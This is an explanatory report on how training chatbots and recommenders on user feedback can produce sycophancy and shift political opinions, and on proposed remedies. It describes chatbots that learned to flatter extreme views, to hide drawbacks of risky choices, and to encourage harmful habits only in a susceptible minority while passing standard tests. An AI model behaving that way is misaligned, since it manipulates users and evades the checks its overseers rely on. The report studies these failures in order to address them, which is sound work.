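Companies have trained chatbots on their users' ratings and reactions, and in the best-documented case the chatbot began to flatter people. Flattery can make people's political views more extreme in the direction they already lean, so it doesn't move everyone toward the same views. A chatbot that gave everyone similar answers might, but the evidence is limited.

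### From ratings to replies

A chatbot runs on a language model, which learns to generate text from a very large amount of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then shapes the replies with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the company scores them on signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the terms used for recommenders, the state is the conversation so far, the action is a reply, and the policy is the language model.

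Paid annotators following written guidelines have traditionally supplied much of this feedback, but users can supply it too. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible signals, including a thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day.

A recommender chooses among existing posts, while a chatbot writes a new reply for one person, who may have just told it what he thinks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that having this information about users makes their feedback easier to exploit than annotators' feedback. The model can learn what pleases each kind of user, but it generally knows nothing about the annotator who will score a reply, so it can learn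 only what pleases annotators on average.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested this on simulated users, partly because repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real people's feedback would have been costly. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In most of the experiments, the same kind of model simulated the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

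In each round, the researchers kept the best-rated and worst-rated sixteenths of the conversations. They treated the best as if users had given them a thumbs up and the worst as if users had given them a thumbs down. They then trained the chatbot on both sets and used the new version in the next round. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits this kind of feedback because it needs only good and bad examples, not two answers to the same question.

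One of the four settings was political. The simulated users were liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right, and each group had 3,200 opening messages. In one message, a user worried that schools were neglecting handwriting and mental arithmetic in favour of screens, and asked whether the chatbot agreed. The chatbot already tended to agree with users before training, and by the end of training it agreed strongly even with the most extreme views.

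A single model therefore learned to tell socialists and the alt-right what each wanted to hear. Each conversation had only one reply, so the chatbot could not earn better ratings later by changing a user's opinion.

Another experiment tested whether the chatbot would treat some users differently. Simulated users described problems such as gambling or drinking. Most rated sound advice highly, but a minority preferred encouragement to continue. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a variant, half of the users preferred encouragement, and only their favourite colour indicated which ones. The chatbot learned that users who liked red would reward encouragement. Political leaning could serve as a similar indicator.

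Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot's scores on these tests did not differ from the original model's, presumably because the test questions rarely resembled messages from those users.

In the setting closest to steering, users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking or gambling. The simulation assumed that users who went ahead would have a good experience and give higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which raised its ratings by making users more likely to go ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic.

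They also tried training over as many as ten steps. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps, but training was unstable, so the result doesn't show that longer horizons are safe. It also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. These models are small and old by current standards, and the more useful evidence now comes from what companies have done with real users.

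### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users too much. According to OpenAI, it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

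The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this combined with other changes, including to memory and the recency of the data, to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the ratings, so we don't know how much of the increase in sycophancy they caused.

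Before launch, a small number of users tried the update and appeared to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive results. User approval therefore served both as a reward during training and as a reason to release the model. Krueger and colleagues studied a similar kind of outer selection in simulation.

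In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a plausible remedy if users eventually tire of flattery. But it would also lengthen the optimization horizon, and a chatbot that people come to depend on might score well on long-term satisfaction too.

### A heart as a reward

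Han and colleagues at Meta published a more detailed example. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a reply with a heart, and about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get hearts. They then used its predictions, together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train versions of a larger model, Llama 3 70B.

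They compared three versions on real users. The weights on helpfulness and safety were always 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason.

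A system rewarded for conversation length would learn almost the opposite of that shortcut. What a system learns therefore depends a good deal on the reward signal, and a result from one kind of feedback may not carry over to another.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they were correlated with retention. When the share of replies a user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the user's odds of being active in the second week were 8% higher, after adjusting for factors such as how many prompts the user had sent. This doesn't show that the hearts, or the replies that received them, brought anyone back, because people who like a chatbot are likely both to give hearts and to return.

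Han and colleagues suggest that future work optimise directly for retention, but warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict. Their reward scored one reply at a time, and they did not measure political content or opinions.

### What an agreeable chatbot does to opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm some participants' views on gun control and to question the views of others, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. Participants rated their position and their certainty before and after the conversation.

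The second experiment had 1,019 participants, used GPT-5, and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants and also used Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The samples were large enough that even a small shift could be detectable. Participants gave their ratings before and after one short conversation, so the results don't show whether the change would last for weeks or grow with repeated use.

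The third experiment tested one-sided facts and validation separately, since flattery usually combines them. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or challenged the participant's view, while others only validated it or disagreed with it. The one-sided facts changed how extreme and certain participants' views were, but their enjoyment came from the validation.

If users give a thumbs up because they enjoyed a response, feedback rewards the warm tone of flattery, which affects their opinions less than one-sided facts do. A chatbot could in principle keep that tone and still present both sides. Meta's chatbot changed mainly in tone, which is consistent with this. However, the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' political setting also rewarded agreement, and a chatbot rewarded for agreeing with users is likely to select facts that support their side.

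Rathje and colleagues produced the flattery with instructions, so none of this depends on feedback training. Chatbots are also commonly agreeable without such instructions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility. The experiments concerned personal conduct, not politics, but they suggest that effects on users are not limited to controversial policy questions.

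### Writing to win votes

Language models can also influence politics by writing for an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each campaign message, the model wrote two versions based on a real candidate's biography. GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 voters with different personalities, each of whom chose one version.

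With the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the version most voters chose. With the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the voters' comments. GPT-4o labelled the messages before and after training.

| Model | Training | Vote share against untrained model | Populist messages | Messages with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 26.7% | 5.7% |
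| Qwen | Winning messages | 52.4% | 30.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen | Text feedback | 53.0% | 29.9% | 7.2% |
| Llama | None | – | 23.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama | Winning messages | 54.2% | 24.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 25.0% | 6.4% |

The paper's headline figures for elections are a 4.9% gain in votes, 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. The gain in votes is from Llama, and the other two figures are from Qwen. The Llama version that gained 4.9 points produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism. These are relative increases, so they look larger than the changes of one to three percentage points in the table.

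Competition for an audience did not always increase disinformation in social media posts. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts with text feedback, but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% of Llama's. El and Zou also tested one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. They did not test campaign messages this way, so the political results depend on GPT-4o mini choosing as voters would.

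In one example, training turned "defender of our Constitution" into an attack on the "radical progressive left". The wording became more hostile, but the message still suited a conservative candidate. The simulated voters chose only once and never changed their views, so the experiment did not test whether such messages would persuade them.

### Why flattery is not steering

In Williams and colleagues' political setting, each user gave one rating and left, so the chatbot did not meet the earlier definition of user tampering, but it still learned to flatter. A chatbot can therefore learn to flatter users without planning to change them. If the flattery hardens their views, the effect is amplification rather than steering.

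A chatbot also has less incentive than a recommender to shift users toward particular preferences, because it doesn't depend on a limited supply of content and can serve users well with the preferences they already have. It can write about lute-making for as long as the user wants to read, and can argue for an obscure political position as readily as for a popular one, unless its safety training prevents it.

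If people with strong opinions talk for longer or leave more hearts, a system that maximised those signals over months would still have an incentive to strengthen users' opinions. Since it could write for both sides, it would probably score highest on them by strengthening whichever views, left-wing or right-wing, each user already leaned towards. That would resemble the political simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans more than the circle of preferences.

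This would require a reward that covers many conversations. The ratings and hearts that OpenAI and Meta described apply to individual replies, although a user's reaction may partly reflect what came before.

### Could one chatbot bring its users closer together?

A widely used model could make people's opinions more alike by giving them all similar answers, even without an incentive to change those opinions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) cites a CNBC report from May 2025 that Meta AI had reached one billion monthly users.

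The effect depends on how closely the answers fit each user. Suppose that a chatbot would give an anonymous user an answer at position s on the political scale. When it knows that a user is at x, it answers at

s + f(x − s),

where f measures the fit. At f = 0, everyone gets the same answer. At f = 1, users hear their own opinion back, and above 1 they hear a more extreme version of it. If each conversation moves a user by a fraction a of the distance to the answer, the distance between the user and s becomes

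[1 − a(1 − f)](x − s).

This distance shrinks with every conversation when f is below 1, so all users approach s, but it grows when f is above 1. The table shows two users after 20 conversations, with s = 1 and a = 0.1 (an invented value).

| Fit to the user (f) | User who starts at −3 | User who starts at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | −4.9 | 4.0 |

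The model assumes that each shift lasts and that people hear nothing else in between, so real changes would be much smaller. But it shows that a chatbot could partly agree with everyone and still draw them together, as at f = 0.5. The chatbot's own political leaning matters most when f is low, because users then end up near s, wherever that is.

Training can also move s. El and Zou's simpler method rewarded whichever message most of the 20 voters preferred, so a model that knew nothing about its reader would learn to suit the majority. Annotators' scores have a similar effect, because the model can learn only what works on average. In Meta's experiment, each version of the model became more cheerful for all the users who received it. This shows how a single change can reach everyone at once, though the convergence was only in the tone of what people read.

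Some evidence suggests that chatbots can bring people's opinions closer together. Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbots made attitudes less extreme in samples that were fairly balanced between Democrats and Republicans, so the two sides probably moved closer together. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes another experiment, in which supporters of the two parties discussed a political issue with a chatbot. The conversations went against partisan expectations, through disagreement from people's own side or agreement from the other. According to the title, such conversations can reduce polarisation, but the researchers used that term for three things: warmth towards each party, beliefs about how far apart the parties are, and people's own positions. Only a change in the last could bring opinions together.

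In both studies, researchers chose to have the chatbot challenge people. But participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments preferred chatbots that agreed with them, so a company that trains on users' approval, or loses customers to a more agreeable rival, is under pressure to raise f.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) studied pandering, their term for how chatbots adapt to the people they talk to. They had ChatGPT talk to different personas and repeated the main analysis with xAI's Grok. The paper's title, *AI Pandering: Constructing Diverging Political Realities through Conversation*, suggests that what chatbots tell people diverges. Because personas have no opinions to change, the study can't show whether real users' views would diverge too.

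The researchers also examined whether pandering carries over into later conversations on unrelated topics, which matters because a chatbot with memory doesn't have to infer a user's politics anew in each conversation. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but said in May 2025 that it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

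## Which preference shifts should be penalised, and do the remedies work?

People's preferences change whether or not a recommender steers them. A new parent starts reading about schools, and a war leads people who ignored foreign policy to follow it closely. Penalising every change would penalise a system for adapting to its users, so designers need a standard for which changes to penalise. In simulations, systems trained with a penalty based on such a standard shift users' preferences less. But every standard proposed so far fails in some cases, and the remedies with the best evidence from real users instead change what the feed contains.

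### Two standards for an acceptable change

Carroll and colleagues name a few kinds of preference change, called "safe shifts", that they trust not to be especially harmful. They treat a large departure from these shifts as a warning, but do not try to define good changes. They accept that this approach will sometimes penalise a harmless system, because no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete.

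The researchers' cruder standard is no change, which means judging the system's choices by the user's initial preferences. Their other standard is natural preference shifts, the changes a user would have undergone without the system's steering. Ideally, these would be the shifts of someone who could take in all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so they use a random feed as an approximation, because it isn't optimised for any goal.

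To measure how far a system departs from either standard, they take the items the user chose and subtract their value under the standard's preferences from their value under her current ones. If the items are worth 7 by her current preferences and 2 by her initial ones, the distance is 5.

Write C for total engagement judged by current preferences, I for the total judged by initial preferences, and N for the total judged by natural ones. The two distances are C − I and C − N. Subtracting a third of each from engagement gives

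C − ⅓(C − I) − ⅓(C − N) = ⅓(C + I + N).

Penalising both distances in this way is therefore the same as maximising C + I + N, the objective Carroll and colleagues used in their experiments.

Suppose a user starts at 130° on the circle of preferences and would have drifted to 80°, her natural preferences, with a random feed. With the penalty, an item's score is the sum of its values under her current, initial and natural preferences. If the system moves her to 270° and shows her an item there, the item scores 1 − 0.77 − 0.98 = −0.75. If she stays at 130° and sees an item there, it scores 1 + 1 + 0.64 = 2.64. The system can still move her, but it no longer gains by showing her items that suit her new preferences.

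### Estimating preferences from logs

A platform's logs record what each user saw and picked, but not what she would have wanted after a month with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues estimate this with the neural network described earlier, which takes a user's history as input and assigns a probability to each preference she might have now. They predict her next pick from these probabilities and an assumed rule for how people choose, and train the network to make its predictions match the logs.

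The network can then simulate a feed that the user never had. At each step, it estimates her preferences, a random recommender produces a feed, the choice rule picks an item, and the simulation adds that item to her history. Many such runs give an estimate of her natural preferences. Replacing the random recommender with one the company plans to launch gives a forecast of how the new system would change her preferences.

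In tests on simulated users, the network predicted preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of the simulation. It did about as well when given a somewhat inaccurate choice rule. Real logs would be harder to learn from, since people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world. The logs would also need to cover many recommenders, because a network trained only on users' responses to one kind of feed has little basis for predicting their responses to another.

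### What the penalty achieved

The table shows the results for systems trained and tested directly on the simulated users. The combined scores are as published and differ slightly from the sums of the rounded figures above them.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long-horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
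| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The penalty raised the long-horizon system's combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 and kept its users closer to both their initial and their natural preferences. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this "slightly lower", but Kuaishou publishes papers about gains of a fraction of a percent. The penalised system's engagement was only about 8% below that of the ordinary myopic system.

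The penalised system's items suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so the system was partly serving outdated preferences.

A company would have to train on the learned network instead of the true rules. When the researchers did this and tested the resulting systems on the original simulated users, the penalised system scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The penalty lowered engagement by about 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48.

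The network was less reliable for judging a finished system. It estimated a combined score of 7.17 for the unpenalised system whose true score was 3.36. It also estimated that this system's items were worth 1.48 by users' natural preferences, when the true value was −1.83. An auditor relying on the network would have concluded that the system still suited the preferences users would have had without it. The network rated both penalised systems well above both unpenalised ones, however, which would be enough to choose between the two kinds.

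### Why a high score does not settle the matter

The penalised system was trained to maximise the same combined score used to evaluate it, so a high score shows that training worked but can't show that the score measures what is good for users. Different weights would have changed the winner's margin, and the simulation doesn't establish which weights are right.

A random feed is not neutral either. If 70% of the political posts on a site come from one party's supporters, about 70% of those in a random feed will too. Users might drift towards that party, and the penalty would count the drift as natural. The supply of posts also depends on the recommender, since people write more of what it has rewarded.

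A different weakness of initial preferences is that they may deserve to change, for example because the user joined at fifteen or believed something false. They are also only the preferences the user had when measurement began. If a platform radicalised someone last year and introduces the penalty today, the penalty discourages shifts away from that person's radical views.

Kasirzadeh and Evans see a similar problem with the separate user models mentioned earlier, which go out of date as people change for their own reasons. Updating a model from the user's behaviour would fix this, but that behaviour also reflects the recommender's influence. They conclude that designers first need to better understand how preferences change independently of the feed.

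### Past, present or future preferences

Better data would not remove the difficulty. Carroll, Foote and colleagues assume that a designer knows exactly how a person's preferences can change, and still find problems with all eight objectives they consider.

| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by current preferences | It pays to create preferences that are easier to satisfy |
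| Satisfaction by final preferences | The system can do anything the person will later approve of |
| Satisfaction by initial preferences | It can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| Satisfaction by natural preferences | It never helps people improve on how they would have changed anyway |
| Current satisfaction, with no influence on preferences allowed | It often leaves the system unable to do anything |
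| Only the next response | It can still favour influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| Only outcomes that no version of the person considers worse than inaction | Inaction is often the only option left |

In their example, a user does not want to see conspiracy theories but would come to like them. Judging by his final preferences is the worst choice. It rewards even a system that acts only once for showing him a conspiracy theory, because he will approve after he becomes a believer. Judging by his initial preferences protects him only if he starts out as a sceptic. If he is already a believer and begins to lose interest, the same objective rewards the system for drawing him back in. Asking him again from time to time may not help, since a believer will say that he wants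 to remain one.

Optimising for a user's initial preferences can even lead a system to change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that maximises the satisfaction of his initial preferences will encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it. Judging by natural preferences gives the same result, since without the assistant he would still have wanted to be a poet.

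The last objective in the table, the researchers' own proposal, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among these policies, the system picks one that cannot be improved under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another. This permits some influence, such as teaching a skill that the person would value both before and after learning it. In the conspiracy example, the sceptic objects to any conspiracy theory, so only inaction is allowed.

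It isn't obvious what inaction would be for a recommender, because a feed has to show something. A blank page, a random feed and a chronological feed would each give a different comparison.

Mathematics also can't determine which influence is legitimate. The numbers in the conspiracy example could equally describe someone who dislikes exercise until a few weeks of it change his mind, and in that case many people would want the assistant to persist. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a system that does very little or make a moral judgement about which influence is acceptable. They point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory that resolves this.

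### A budget for influence

Limiting the amount of influence might avoid having to classify every change as good or bad. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a budget. They compare the preferences a person is expected to have under the system with those expected under a baseline policy, and call the distance between them at step t Δ(t). A system is acceptable only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step,

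where B is the total budget and δ is a cap on each step. The baseline can vary with the purpose. For a feed it might be minimal intervention, while for educational software it might be a human tutor, who is supposed to change what students care about.

Suppose a user would stay at 1 on the left-right scale under the baseline, and a recommender moves her to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 over three days. Her distances from the baseline are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2. The system is within its total budget of B = 2 but exceeds the cap of δ = 0.5 on the third day. Without the cap, it would exceed the budget on the fifth day even if she stayed at 1.6, because a lasting shift counts again every day.

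As written, Kanwal and Tran's cap limits how far the user can be from the baseline at any time, although they describe it as a limit on the speed of change. It would allow a jump of 0.5 in one day but forbid a drift of 0.6 over a year.

Measuring influence by the change in a user's expected preferences can also miss shifts. If a feed is equally likely to move her three points to the left or three points to the right, her expected position stays the same, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would avoid this.

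A budget for each person also does little to prevent concentration. Take the ten users from the first section, who start at 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and suppose that no one may move more than one point from where they would otherwise be. A system could still move them to 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, which doubles the largest group of users within one point of each other from four to eight. Carroll and colleagues also apply their penalty to each user separately. A rule against concentration would have to compare the spread of the whole population with what it would have been under the baseline.

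Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch and report no experiments. They leave open how to choose the baseline, how to measure the distance and how large the budget should be. They combine the budget with other conditions, including that a person should endorse the outcome afterwards and that the system should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. The endorsement condition relies on her final preferences, so on its own it could allow the system to convert the conspiracy sceptic.

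### Removing the reward for changing people

Other designs are meant to remove the incentive rather than penalise its effects, and the simplest is myopic training. In the simulation on the circle, myopic training raised the combined score from 6.33 to 9.69 and lowered engagement by about 24%. But it has the weaknesses described earlier, including clickbait and the return of long-term incentives through outer selection.

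A long-horizon system could instead receive credit for later clicks only if they do not depend on having changed the user. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily specify a goal for it and a system could easily harm it by acting on it deliberately. They suggest that political beliefs may be an example. Their method calculates the reward each action would have earned if the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action.

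They illustrate this with a robot whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the robot can push him into the river. An ordinary learner pushes him. With the path-specific objective, the robot calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing him gains nothing and it takes the long route. If he falls in by accident, the robot takes the short route, so it still responds to changes in the person's position but has no incentive to cause them.

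In the earlier worked example, a path-specific objective holds the moderate user's preferences fixed. It values every partisan item at 0.3 of a click and every moderate item at 0.5, so the system shows him moderate items however long its horizon is. If his friends later turn him into a partisan, the system can start again from his new preferences and show him partisan items.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues. They tried three assumptions about how preferences would have developed by default: that they would have stayed at their starting values, that they would have developed as they do under a random feed, or that each user would have come to like their favourite topic slightly more at every step. The method slowed the drift in preferences by a similar amount under all three. Accuracy hardly changed, and training took less than 15%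 longer. Users' loyalty to the service still grew, as intended, because the researchers did not treat loyalty as delicate.

The drift continued, however. Even random recommendations caused some, because these simulated users like anything more once they have seen it. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they repeat the same topics. The method removes the system's incentive to change users' preferences, so it is safe only if a system without that incentive does little harm by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability. They think political preferences may have it, because most people already cope with attempts to influence them from many directions, but they offer no test.

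If the posts that most engage a user also radicalise him, the method does not protect him. This happens in the earlier case, where partisan items are more popular from the start. The penalty used by Carroll and colleagues could also fail in that case, because partisan items score better by the user's initial preferences too.

The method is hard to apply to real people for another reason. Farquhar and colleagues show that when effects unfold over more than one step, experiments alone cannot determine the quantity the system is supposed to maximise. A platform can show someone a partisan item, but it can't then observe how she would respond to the next item if the first had not changed her opinions. It would need a simulator, and the result would depend on the simulator's assumptions about how people change.

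### Ranking by something other than engagement

Platforms can also change what they rank by, without modelling preference change. For example, they can ask users whether they want more posts like the ones they have seen, and rank by the predicted answers. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by such answers, the tweets people saw were less angry, but fewer came from the other political side.

Surveys can correct for posts that people click on and regret, but the answers reflect the preferences users have when asked, including any the system has changed. The convert in the conspiracy example will say that he wants more conspiracy theories. A system that maximises positive survey answers over many months can therefore gain by changing what users want, just as one that maximises clicks can.

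Another option is to favour posts that appeal to people on both sides of a political divide, which researchers call bridging. The largest field test of this and related ideas is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items in participants' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds and sent them to a server, which could reorder them, remove some or add others. The researchers randomly assigned the 9,386 people in the sample to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives.

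| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of the two parties | Lower, not significant |
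| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings together, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, as people felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. The gap has grown by 0.6 points a year in the United States, so this would reverse about two and a half years of growth. Trust in other people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

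The effect is small, and the researchers had planned to test ten main outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. But effects in other experiments were of a similar size, at 2.1 points in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X and just under 1 point in Levy's experiment with news subscriptions on Facebook. Stray and colleagues' study also lasted much longer than the week or so of reranking in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, so novelty is a less likely explanation.

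The evidence for cross-party approval itself is weaker than the overall result suggests. Diverse Approval, the ranking that applies the idea most directly, had no significant effect of its own. The experiment also did not test a ranking based on real approval from both sides, because a language model guessed what the average Republican and Democrat would find valuable.

### What better feeds cost

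Stray and colleagues found that the rankings reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. One of the rankings, Diverse Approval, significantly reduced time on X. They conclude that a platform can't assume its existing feed achieves the best trade-off between engagement and social benefit.

People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of four survey questions. The decline was largest for Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064). The researchers suggest that news can be unpleasant to read, and that these rankings may have replaced posts from accounts that people valued.

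These results show that the choice of signal can affect which ranking a company adopts. Add News reduced hostility by as much as any other ranking, but a company that chose its feed by users' reported experiences would probably have rejected it. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking reduced hostility by almost as much without a significant decline in reported experience, so it is the more practical option.

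The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. It also changed the feeds of individuals, not whole networks. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because writers and politicians would then have a reason to post more constructively. That is plausible, but this experiment could not test it. The sample also leaned left, with 62% identifying as Democrats or Democratic-leaning.

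Reducing hostility is different from reducing concentration. The main results concern feelings about the parties, not positions on issues. A feed that always favours posts both sides like might draw its readers towards the same moderate views, concentrating opinion around the centre. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict more constructive without enforcing consensus. To check that a ranking achieves this, researchers would need to measure the spread of opinions as well as the warmth between parties.

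### A right to a different feed

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) lets users avoid personalised ranking on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each recommender system on these services must have at least one option that does not use profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. The act also requires these companies to assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections, including risks from the design of their recommenders. Forecasting how a new system would shift users' preferences, as Carroll and colleagues propose, could meet part of this requirement.

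New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) requires a platform to get a parent's consent before giving someone under 18 what it calls an "addictive feed", which selects posts using data about that user.

A feed without profiling can still concentrate what people see. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, ranking posts by overall popularity, which uses no personal profile, made randomly paired users' behaviour more alike than any other method did. The European rule also leaves the choice of feed to users, and in the experiment on X, the opinions of people who switched off the ranked feed did not move back.
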